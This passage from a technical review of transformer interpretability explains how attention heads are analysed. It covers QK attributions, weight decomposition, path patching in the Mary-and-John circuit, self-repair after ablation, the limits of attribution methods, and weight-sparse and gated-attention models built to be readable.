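Absence rules were common even in the first layer. The paper's figure for features with a potential distractor is over a quarter in one place and over a third in another. Distractors appeared in about 5% to 25% of the texts that matched a skip-gram rule. Inserting a distracting word at the start of such texts made the feature less active, and each further copy of the word reduced its activation more.

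The rules assume that one feature at each position determines the attention score. A real score is the sum of contributions from many feature pairs, so the meanings of "If" and "then" might raise it while the distance between them lowers it. The rules also assume that the key features that attract attention are the ones that supply the content. In the banana example, attention depended on whether the colour fitted, but the content was largely generic.

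A rule based on one feature works well only if the other features contribute little. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tests a similar assumption for MLPs, but not for attention scores. It uses a crosscoder, an autoencoder that describes several layers with one shared set of features.

Interactions in the MLPs were far from sparse by default. Keeping only the strongest feature at each MLP unit retained 10% of the performance that the crosscoder's full reconstruction recovered. An extra training penalty on the other features raised this to 63%. However, the fidelity of the full reconstruction itself fell from above 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last, so simple interactions between features in deep layers are of limited use for explaining what the model does.

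### Splitting the weights instead of the vectors

A different way to avoid leftover errors is to split the query and key matrices themselves. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents. Each reads one direction of its input and writes one direction of its output. For head $h$, a query subcomponent $c$ reads direction $v_c$ and writes $u^h_c$, and a key subcomponent $c'$ reads $v'_{c'}$ and writes $u'^h_{c'}$. The score is again a sum over pairs:

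$$\text{score}^h_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_{c,\,c'} (x_i \cdot v_c)\,\big(u^h_c \cdot u'^h_{c'}\big)\,(x_j \cdot v'_{c'}).$$

For models that rotate queries and keys, the middle factor includes the rotation, so it shows how a pair's effect changes with distance.

A matrix can be split in this way in endless variations, and training selects one:

1. A small additional network estimates which subcomponents the model needs at each token.
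2. The method switches off the others, fully or partly, in many combinations. It chooses some combinations at random and others deliberately to do the most damage.
3. It adjusts the subcomponents so that the model's output changes as little as possible, with penalties for needing many of them.

The damaging combinations are included to expose subcomponents that cancel each other out. If two subcomponents push the output in opposite directions, removing both may change nothing, even though removing only one changes the output a lot. A method that tested only their joint removal would wrongly discard both.

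Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The model used about 10,000 of the 38,912 subcomponents, and needed an average of 205 at each token. In the second attention layer, the queries used 15 subcomponents and the keys used 48. All the attention scores in that layer therefore reduce to at most 720 kinds of query-key pair, plus a remainder that the training is meant to make unimportant.

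One pair accounts for attention to the previous token and others nearby. Both of its subcomponents are needed on more than 96% of tokens, and their interaction is strongest at short distances. The pair operates in several heads. Removing its query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had paid much attention to them. So most heads in the layer do what this model's "previous-token head" does, though that head does it most clearly. Kamath and colleagues found something different for "Aunt Sally", where the link to the previous token depended on names and titles.

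Another query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" and interacts with a key subcomponent for "it". Together they detect phrases like "it is", mainly in one head and to a lesser extent in a second. The detector is crude and often links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

The decomposition is less accurate than these clear examples suggest. With only the subcomponents it marks as needed, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. The decomposition's robustness is also limited. After 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, the output's Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original's was 0.83, where 0 means no difference, and after 160 steps it was 25. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness is not necessarily desirable, but it is unclear how much robustness is enough.

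One example shows a risk for any method that reduces a prediction to a few components. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Six subcomponents on their own gave it 0.895, and they suggest a simple explanation in which one path carries "female" from "princess" and another uses the verb "lost" to predict a pronoun. But when the researchers switched other subcomponents partly back on in the most damaging combination, the probability fell below 0.0005. A set of 150 subcomponents still gave 0.443 under the same treatment. The six are enough to produce the word, but they leave out most of what keeps the model from predicting something else.

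### What the same heads do on other text

Prompts about aunts or bananas show only what a head does on those prompts. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built a tool that collects the passages of ordinary text on which a head is most active, along with the head's QK attributions. They used it to re-examine heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier studies had explained using narrow tasks.

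One of these heads was known for attending from one line break to the previous one, which helps the model track line width. On ordinary text it also links the pieces of split words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the pieces of years, such as "1" and "776". Its queries, keys and outputs form a separate cluster for each behaviour, so the head probably performs three unrelated functions.

A correct description of a behaviour can still be too broad. QK attributions suggested that the head handled all years from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tested each year in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

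The head that had selected the right answer in multiple-choice questions has a wider role than the name "attends to correct answers" suggests. None of the passages where it was most active contained such a question. In a sentiment task and in a dialogue, it used entirely different features but still attended to content that the model had marked as relevant and was about to repeat. Features for different kinds of relevant content are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. Luger and colleagues think the head has a single general function, but they have no description precise enough to test on every passage. The earlier interventions still explain how the head affected the model's answer to the question about World War II.

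A third head seems to attend to things that do not belong together. In 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one was foreign, the foreign city received the most attention from the country's name in 98% of cases. A country and its cities point in somewhat similar directions in the residual stream, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. The foreign city receives more attention because the country's query and its own cities' keys point in opposing directions, with a similarity of −0.47, while the similarity for cities elsewhere is about zero.

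On ordinary text the pattern was much harder to recognise. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an apparently irrelevant "a". In the QK attributions, the top pair was an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambian feature at "a". An earlier head had put the Zambian feature there after attending from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The median weight with the other African countries was 0.27. But many of the passages where the head was most active did not clearly fit the rule, and the researchers believe they have explained only part of what it does with places.

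## Testing whether a reported interaction is real

Luger and colleagues could check their account of the head that singles out foreign cities by putting other countries into the sentence. Most reported interactions are harder to check, because nobody knows in advance which tokens interact inside a language model. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model on a task whose rules they wrote.

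### Models whose rules are known

In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) trained small networks to distinguish well-formed strings of an artificial language from strings with one symbol changed. The networks classified every training and test string correctly. No shortcut should achieve that, so they had very probably learned the language's rules. An interaction method should therefore give its highest scores to the symbols that the rules connect.

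In one language, the first two symbols must be identical and the rest are random, so only that first pair matters. For example, "aabcb" is well formed and "cabcb" is not. In the other, called Dyck-2, round and square brackets must be properly nested, as in "([])()", so every bracket depends on its partner. For each symbol, Jumelet and Zuidema ranked its interactions with all the others and scored the correct partner's position from 0 (last) to 1 (first). A random ranking would average about 0.5.

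The results for Dyck-2 depended on what replaced the hidden brackets:

| Method | Zero vector | Bracket of the other type | Brackets sampled to fit the visible ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing both symbols at once | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.956 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.583 | 0.999 | 0.991 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.591 | 0.837 | not tested |

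(These figures are for a recurrent network. Jumelet and Zuidema observed similar results with Transformers.)

Swapping the bracket type works so well because it gives matched pairs a larger joint effect than other pairs. Suppose the output is 1 for a well-formed string and 0 otherwise. Swapping a single bracket always breaks the string, but swapping both brackets of a matched pair turns "()" into "[]" and leaves it well formed. With everything else visible, the joint effect is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2 for a matched pair and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for any other pair. A zero vector, by contrast, isn't a bracket, and the network never received one in training.

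No baseline was best for every method. In the language with two identical symbols, integrated Hessians scored 1.00 with replacements from well-formed strings and 0.31 with replacements from corrupted ones. Archipelago, which measures the effect of keeping only a chosen set of symbols, scored 0.24 with the first kind of replacement and 1.00 with the second. A perfect score means only that a method ranked the right pair first. Removing both symbols at once gets a perfect score, but it doesn't subtract the effect of removing each one alone, so the result doesn't measure the size of the interaction.

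Jumelet and Zuidema then tried the methods on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, after training it to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. They checked whether each word interacted most strongly with the word that governs it grammatically. The best score was 0.757, and the zero vector, which had done badly on brackets, now gave some of the highest scores. The experiment can't show whether the results on artificial languages don't carry over or RoBERTa relies less on grammatical links than one might expect. Grammar may also be a better standard for testing interactions in some models than in others. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) finds that, after controlling for the distance between words, interactions strongly track grammatical closeness in models trained to fill in hidden words, but not in left-to-right models.

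A model may not have learned a rule that holds in its data. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024) describes training a simplified attention layer on sequences with planted four-token interactions. A single layer could learn only the best pairwise approximation, so a method that reported only pairwise interactions would have described that model correctly. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026), which deals with tables of numbers, therefore runs each test twice. In one run, the true function serves as the model, so any error comes from the explanation method. In the other, the model is fitted to noisy samples and may have missed a real interaction or learned a spurious one.

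Ranking scores can't detect false positives, because some pair always ranks first, even when no pair interacts. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) addresses this problem for interactions between attributes of the personas that a language model adopts, rather than between tokens. Its benchmark uses real answers from three models to generate data with no interactions, then adds some by shifting the answers of chosen personas. When none are added, any interaction a method reports is a false positive. A similar test for token interactions would be valuable.

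### Changing the network while it runs

Researchers test a claim about a particular head in a real language model by changing the head's output and observing the effect. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used three versions of this method to work out how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They measured the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", which averaged 3.56 over many such sentences.

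The simplest test is ablation, which removes the attention head. Setting the head's output to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on its average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues instead replaced the output with its average over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. This keeps the grammatical information and removes the information about which name is repeated.

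Activation patching takes the head's output from a contrasting prompt and lets all later components respond. The change in the logits then includes every route by which the head matters. To isolate one route, from a sending head to a receiver such as the query of a later head, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on the contrasting prompt, and record all activations.
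2. Run the original prompt again with every head frozen at its original output, except the sender, which gets its output from the contrasting prompt. The MLPs and normalisation operate as usual.
3. Record the value that the receiver would have had in this run.
4. Run the original prompt once more, changing only the receiver to the recorded value. Everything after it responds normally.
5. Compare the logit difference with the original one.

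Freezing the other heads in the second step blocks every route that passes through an intermediate head.

"Interpretability in the Wild" works backwards from the logits to explain how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It found three "name mover" heads that attend from the last position to "Mary" and copy it. Four earlier heads change the name movers' queries so that the name movers avoid "John". Those four heads read from the second "John", where even earlier heads have marked the name as repeated. The full circuit has 26 heads.

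Patching can also test for joint effects inside the network. The four heads that act on the queries send two signals, one for the position of the first "John" and one for the name. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which one or both signals differed. The logit difference was 3.55 with both signals intact, 2.45 with a random name signal, −0.99 with the position signal reversed, and −1.96 with both changes. The joint effect is 3.55 − 2.45 + 0.99 − 1.96 = 0.13, so the two signals contribute almost independently.

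With all heads outside the circuit ablated, the logit difference was still 87% of the full model's. A smaller circuit that left out two whole groups of heads did about as well, though, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the resulting logit differences. The two stayed close when they removed heads at random or one functional group at a time. But when they searched for the set of heads whose removal would produce the largest gap, the gap reached 3.09, so the model has ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out.

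Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by eliminating the repeated name, then repeating "Mary" too should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made the model rank "John", the wrong answer, above "Mary" 23% of the time. This happened only 0.4% of the time when the added sentence repeated "John" instead, so the errors weren't caused simply by adding a sentence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of such examples without knowing the circuit.

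### When other heads compensate

Removing all three name movers at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads compensated, including eight "backup" heads that normally contribute little. An analyst relying on ablation alone would have concluded that the name movers hardly mattered.

Dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so rewards redundancy, may explain some of the compensation, as Wang and colleagues suspected. It can't explain all of it, because McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found attention layers compensating for one another in models trained without dropout (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023). *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the compensation in the Mary and John task to weaker suppression rather than substitution. Two heads normally suppress names the model is about to repeat, but once the name movers are removed, these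 heads attend less to the name and suppress it less.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured compensation for single heads on ordinary text. They compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct contribution to it:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If a head contributes 0.5 directly to a logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is the difference, 0.3. Self-repair occurred when many of the later-layer heads in several model families were removed. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens, and removing a head sometimes improved the prediction. Therefore, no fixed correction can convert an ablation result into a measure of a head's normal role.

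Possibly 30% of the effect comes from the final layer normalisation, which most analyses treat as a constant. Removing a head's output tends to shorten the residual vector, and dividing by a smaller scaling factor enlarges everything that remains. With $S$ and $S'$ for the factor before and after,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

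Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and the ratio is 1.02. Ablating the head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio for a head in the last attention layer of a small Pythia model, on the tokens where the head contributed most. The ratio exceeded 1 for 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, and for all of them when they set the output to zero. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) identifies another passive source of this effect in the softmax, which redistributes attention after an ablation.

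A small ablation effect can therefore mean that a head did nothing or that something else made up for its absence. Researchers can tell these apart by comparing the head's direct contribution with the ablation result, or by removing the head together with its likely substitutes. The same ambiguity affects tests of whether an explanation lists all the parts that matter. As Kadem and Zheng point out, such tests assume that removing one component has the same effect whether or not another is present.

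### Removing tokens and asking people

Most comparisons of token rankings, including those for DecompX, AttnLRP and UNPACK, remove the top-ranked tokens and measure how much the output changes. A good score means that a method ranks influential tokens highly, but it is weak evidence about interactions, because a method can rank "not" and "good" at the top without showing that "not" reverses "good". Fit scores like those of SPEX test combinations of tokens, but only on masked texts.

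Masking can also mislead the test, because a large change in the output may come from the damage to the text. *ICE* (2026) compares deleting the tokens with the highest attention rankings to replacing them with retrieved text, which keeps the input closer to normal. The table shows how often removing these tokens had more effect than removing random ones.

| Model and task | Deletion (%) | Retrieved text (%) |
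|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, sentence pairs | 86.4 | 42.6 |
| Qwen, sentence pairs | 77.3 | 77.5 |
| Qwen, film reviews | 68.4 | 59.6 |
| GPT-2, film reviews | 60.6 | 52.4 |

For Llama-3.2, attention scores very well on one measure but worse than chance on the other. For Qwen on sentence pairs, the two measures agree, which is more convincing than any single high score.

Other remedies change what the test measures. Jumelet and Zuidema mention retraining the model without the top-ranked features, which makes the shortened inputs resemble its training data but tests a different model. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses a second language model to fill the masked positions with fluent text that changes the label. An attribution method does well if replacing a small share of positions is enough to change the label. The input stays natural,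 but the new words add evidence of their own, so the test partly measures how suitable those positions are for inserting a contrary opinion.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines attributions as faithful only if they predict the effects of an intervention and the model was trained on inputs altered in that way. Few trained language models meet the second condition. The small arithmetic model of Baniecki and colleagues does, because they included the mask token in its training.

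Comparing explanations with human labels avoids masking, but it measures how plausible an explanation is to people rather than how faithful it is to the model. The *ICE* experiments tested whether plausible explanations are also more faithful, using sentence pairs in which people had marked the relevant words. Across three language models and two explanation methods, the correlation between overlap with the human labels and faithfulness never exceeded 0.04 in either direction. Human labels are useful for judging whether a model relies on the right evidence, but only after another test has established which evidence it uses.

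Agreement between attribution methods does not establish that a reported interaction is real. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) notes that integrated gradients and Shapley values can be identical by construction for a linear classifier, then tests features in GPT-2 small by switching them off. Disagreement between methods is common even where the correct answer is known, and *AttributionLab* (2023) found no consensus among them in its synthetic settings.

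### Opposite behaviours with the same attribution

Some questions can't be answered from attributions, however accurately they are computed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the total change in the model's output from the baseline. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

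For example, suppose two models each take one input, $x$, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. The first model outputs $x$. The second model's output rises from 0 to 1.5 at $x = 0.5$, then falls to 1 at $x = 1$. Any attribution method that satisfies completeness must give the input an attribution of 1 in both models, but raising the input slightly above 1 increases the first model's output and decreases the second's.

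The theorem extends this to any input under two assumptions. The feature must be able to vary around its actual value, with at least part of the baseline outside the range of interest. The class of models must also be rich enough to combine any chosen behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, which ReLU networks of moderate size can do. Then, for any rule that uses only the attribution to decide between two local behaviours,

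$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1,$$

where these are the worst-case rates of recognising each behaviour correctly. Random guessing achieves the same.

This theorem describes the worst case, and the methods might work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. In almost all cases, Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output, and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to that feature. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

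The proposed remedy is to run the model on many altered inputs. For ten features and a model whose output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of sensitivities with no false alarms. The theorem concerns features with many possible values, such as the entries of an embedding. Tokens often need fewer runs because masking leaves each one either visible or hidden. Four runs are enough to determine how a pair of tokens behaves under one kind of masking with the rest of the text fixed.

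The theorem doesn't cover interaction indices, but they lose information in a similar way because they average over contexts. "Never" and "fails" had a Shapley interaction of 6, the average of their joint effect with "impress" hidden (4) and visible (8). Values of −2 and 14 would give the same index, although the two words would work against each other in one context.

### The same output with different internals

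Looking inside the network doesn't remove all ambiguity. *The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) examines token decoding, which interprets the vector at an intermediate position by applying the model's output layer to it. The paper tests this method on vision Transformers, whose tokens are small image patches. If the image shows an elephant, people expect the patches on the elephant to score higher for "elephant" than the background patches do.

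For each model, they calculated the share of images in which this was true. It was at least two thirds for 19 of 25 image classifiers, and about 98% for a standard one. But it was only 1.4% for the classifier DeiT-S/16, where the background nearly always scored higher. It was at most 22.5% for each of the 26 models trained to match images with captions. Almost all the classifiers were accurate, so the inverted maps weren't a sign of failure.

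Schaffer and colleagues then trained hundreds of small Transformers on random noise with an object planted in it. Whether the maps came out normal or inverted depended most on how strongly the object's values varied compared with the background. Even with identical data and settings, models with different random starting points could produce opposite maps.

They explain how this is possible with a one-layer Transformer that must recognise an object among $N$ positions. Its value matrix is

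$$W_V = (N+1)\,\alpha I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. For every $\alpha > 0$ and every $\alpha \le -1$, there are weights with which the model computes the best possible classifier and gives exactly the same logits. If $\alpha$ is positive, the object's position scores higher on average. If $\alpha$ is −1 or less, the background does. As $\alpha$ grows very large in either direction, the difference disappears. The same optimal rule therefore has infinitely many implementations, and the training loss gives no reason to prefer the readable ones.

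These results don't transfer directly to language models like GPT. A left-to-right model learns to predict the next token at every position, so its output layer is at least trained on all the final vectors, whereas an image classifier's output layer usually uses only the vector of one special token. A BERT classifier that predicts from CLS is more like the image classifier. The toy model also has only one attention layer, and it does not predict which kind of map a real model will have. Schaffer and colleagues did not test gradient-based explanations.

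Jain and Wallace found different attention weights that gave nearly the same output, but they found them separately for each text, by shuffling or by an automated search. Here, different sets of model weights give identical outputs on every input. Since $\alpha$ scales the value matrix, norm-based analysis would probably give different results for these models too. No test that uses only outputs could tell them apart, so a claim about a model's internals has to be tested by intervening on that particular model.

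### Matching the test to the claim

An explanation of "not good" might make any of four claims, and evidence for one doesn't establish the others.

| Claim | Test it needs | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Content moved from "not" to "good" | Replace "not", or patch its value vector in one head, and check whether the vector at "good" changes | Replacing the word changes every route at once, while patching one head may miss others |
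| The output depended on that content | Patch only that route and measure the output | Later components may compensate, or react to an unnatural replacement |
| The two words acted jointly | Run the model with both words, each word alone and neither, then repeat with a different kind of mask | The result can change with the mask, the measured output and the other visible words |
| A particular head was responsible | Use path patching from that head to a named receiver, and ablate the head alone and together with possible backups | The head may behave differently on other text, and the search may miss a backup |

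## Building the explanation into the architecture

Ordinary training improves a model's predictions but does nothing to make its internals readable. When a readable network and an unreadable one predict equally well, as with the vision Transformers whose token maps came out normal or inverted, training can produce either. Designers of built-in explanations therefore restrict a model's weights, attention links or value vectors so that its parts show which tokens interact and how.

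### Setting most weights to zero

In an ordinary Transformer, every MLP unit can read from and write to every entry of the residual stream, so a model can spread one concept over many entries and pack several concepts into each. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI made this difficult in GPT-2-style models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. The matrices started dense, and the share of weights kept fell over roughly the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also restricted activations, though less strictly, leaving one in four non-zero.

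They then wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss. To do this, they put an on-off switch on every MLP neuron, every entry of a query, key or value vector, and every point where the model reads from or writes to the residual stream. A node that was switched off was held at its average activation on ordinary training text.

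At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with a similar overall loss. Switching off only the nodes in a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early MLP produces two signals at the opening quote. One is positive for either kind of quote, and the other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. Its query at the last token is always positive, so it attends to the opening quote and copies the quote's type to the end of the string. A single key entry explains why the head attends there, whereas in a dense model researchers would need QK attributions to find the reason.

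Another circuit decides whether to close a flat list or a nested one. One head has a query close to zero, so it attends equally to all tokens and calculates roughly

$$\text{depth signal} \approx \frac{\text{number of open brackets}}{\text{number of tokens}}.$$

A second head compares this signal with a threshold, so the mechanism should fail on long lists. In an invented example, a nested list with 2 open brackets in 40 tokens gives a signal of 0.05, while a flat list with 1 open bracket in 10 tokens gives 0.1. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the full model closes long nested lists as if they were flat. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they may count brackets in a similar way. Unmatched brackets in a code comment before the list caused the opposite error.

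A third circuit tracks whether the variable "current" holds a set or a string. It resembles induction. An early head copies the variable's name to the position of its value, and a later head finds that position by matching the name.

These are the clearest cases, and Gao and colleagues chose the three tasks for their apparent simplicity. They spent about a day of work on each. The description of the bracket circuit leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons.

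Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable models. Making the matrices larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improved both performance and readability. But the researchers could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still lists this as a challenge. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao writes of a "terrible cost" and regards having to train a new model as a drawback he accepts for the sake of clean circuits.

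### Checking the small circuits

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment on simple English stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two tasks, with a weaker advantage on a third. But some of the circuits did not describe what the models were doing.

One test used a nonsense task, in which the next word had to be "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed around 10 nodes. The model never learned the nonsense task, so the circuit found for it can't be how the model performs it.

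In the full model, one head attended strongly from the last token to the name, but the pruned circuit for "he" and "she" did not show this. The head had no query or key nodes left in the circuit, so it attended equally to every token. The circuit still gave the right answer because the head's remaining value nodes responded strongly to names and hardly at all to other words.

Some circuits also failed on new prompts. In sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should match the first person's gender. The prompts used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that got nearly every prompt wrong when both people had the same gender. The full model got 81% of those prompts right.

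Drori blames the pruning, not the sparse training. Removing nodes shrinks the residual vector, and the final normalisation then enlarges whatever is left, as it does in self-repair. When Drori froze the normalisation, the circuits became much larger. Drori also set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Using zeros usually gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. The results therefore do not refute the three circuits in the original paper, but they show that a small, readable circuit in a sparse model needs the same tests as one in a dense model.

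Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided circuits and examined single weights in the MLPs. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for those positions. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' model, the rule was that the token is "import" or "from". To test a rule, they switched the weight back on only where the rule held and calculated

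$$\text{recovery} = \frac{L_{\text{off}} - L_{\text{rule}}}{L_{\text{off}} - L_{\text{normal}}},$$

where each $L$ is the loss with the weight off everywhere, on only where the rule holds, or on everywhere. A rule passed if its recovery was at least 0.75, if switching the weight on everywhere *except* where the rule held recovered at most 0.25, and if the rule covered no more than half of the text.

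| Model | Weights that pass on the text used to write the rule (%) | Weights that pass reliably on new text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4 | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0 | 0.4 |

The fall from 12–13% to around 1% in the dense models shows how easily a language model can write a convincing rule that fits by accident. The gap between sparse and dense models remained whichever language model wrote the rules, although the percentages varied a lot.

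Such a rule identifies the inputs on which a weight matters, but not what the weight computes. Even the longer rules rarely involved more than two or three neighbouring tokens, so the study provides evidence about single words and short phrases but not about links between distant tokens.

### Removing attention links from a trained model

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, avoid training from scratch. They take an existing model, add a gate to every attention link, and continue training. The gate $G_{ij}$ is open with a probability that depends on the query and the key:

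$$P(G_{ij} = 1) = \sigma(q_i k_j^\top), \qquad \text{head output} = \left[ G \odot \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right) \right] V,$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A softmax weight is never exactly zero, but a closed gate lets nothing through. The remaining weights no longer have to sum to one either, so a head with nothing to do can close all its gates. In BERT, heads in that position seem to place their attention on SEP.

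The further training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss below a target. The pressure to close gates increases when the loss is under the target and decreases when it is over. An additional term keeps the outputs close to those of the original model.

| Model | Tokens per text | Original loss | Target loss | Links kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 64 | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22 |
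| OLMo-7B | 512 | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44 |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets. On a 64-token text, an average head in the sparse GPT-2 uses fewer than ten links. The paper says this makes attention sparse "without sacrificing performance". That is nearly true, but the higher targets amount to increases of about 2% and 4% in perplexity, a standard measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token.

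The sparse models were much easier to analyse. Draye and colleagues needed 61 heads to explain 90% of the original GPT-2's preference for the right letter when copying a sequence, and 9 for the sparse version. Across their tasks, including the one about Mary and John, explaining the sparse models took 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

They also traced how GPT-2 completes "The opposite of 'large' is" with "small". In the sparse model, five heads carried 80% of the influence from "large" to the answer, compared with more than forty in the original. The keys of these heads depended on features for "opposite" and "large", which agrees with what Kamath and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Computing such a graph took minutes instead of hours because closed links contribute exactly zero.

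These graphs rely on cross-layer transcoders, separately trained networks that replace a model's MLPs with sparse features. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a small artificial model, that a transcoder can turn a circuit of several steps into a sum of one-step circuits that behaves the same. Draye and colleagues' graph has a one-step route from "large" to "small". The sparse model could work that way, but the model could also use a longer route that the transcoder reduced to one step.

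### Making value vectors readable

The gates restrict which links exist and leave the content that passes through them as it was. Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, restricts the content. In the simplest version, every entry of a value vector goes through a logistic function:

$$V = \sigma(XW_V), \qquad \text{head output} = AVW_O.$$

Each entry is now between 0 and 1 and should measure how strongly a feature is present at a token. The head averages these entries over the positions it attends to. If an entry is 1 at "politicians" and 0 everywhere else, and the head gives "politicians" a weight of 0.6, the weighted average is 0.6.

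The matrix $W_O$, which turns the averages into a change in the residual stream, is unrestricted. Oskin first tried the reverse, tying each head's output to the vocabulary so that it could be read as a list of words. The heads learned to output roughly how common each word is, which requires no information from the text, and their values became constants.

Bounded values can still be vague, so training adds up to two penalties:

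$$\lambda_s \sum v \;+\; \lambda_c \sum v(1 - v).$$

The first penalty pushes values towards 0, so that an entry responds only to certain tokens. The second is largest at 0.5 and pushes values towards 0 or 1. With ordinary values, the first penalty would achieve nothing, because the model could halve all its values and double $W_O$ without changing its output. The outputs of a logistic function can't be rescaled this way.

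A second version calculates two sets of entries, $A$ and $B$, and uses $A \odot B$ ("A and B") and $A \odot (1 - B)$ ("A but not B") as the values. For $A = 0.9$ and $B = 0.8$, the values are 0.72 and 0.18. These values build a joint effect into the head, but only between two features at the *same* token. For "not good", an earlier layer would first have to bring information about "not" to the position of "good".

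Oskin calls an entry selective if it varies with the text and is within 0.1 of 0 or 1 on more than half of tokens. In the modified heads, 38% to 62% of entries were selective, depending on the version and the penalties, with higher shares in deeper layers. The table gives results for the penalties Oskin recommends for each version. LAMBADA tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage.

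| Values | Selective entries (%) | LAMBADA accuracy (%) | LAMBADA perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | | 25.4 | 109 |
| Bounded, half of heads | 57 | 25.7 | 113 |
| Bounded, all heads | 59 | 23.1 | 146 |
| "And" / "but not", half of heads | 44 | 25.4 | 116 |
| "And" / "but not", all heads | 56 | 23.7 | 144 |

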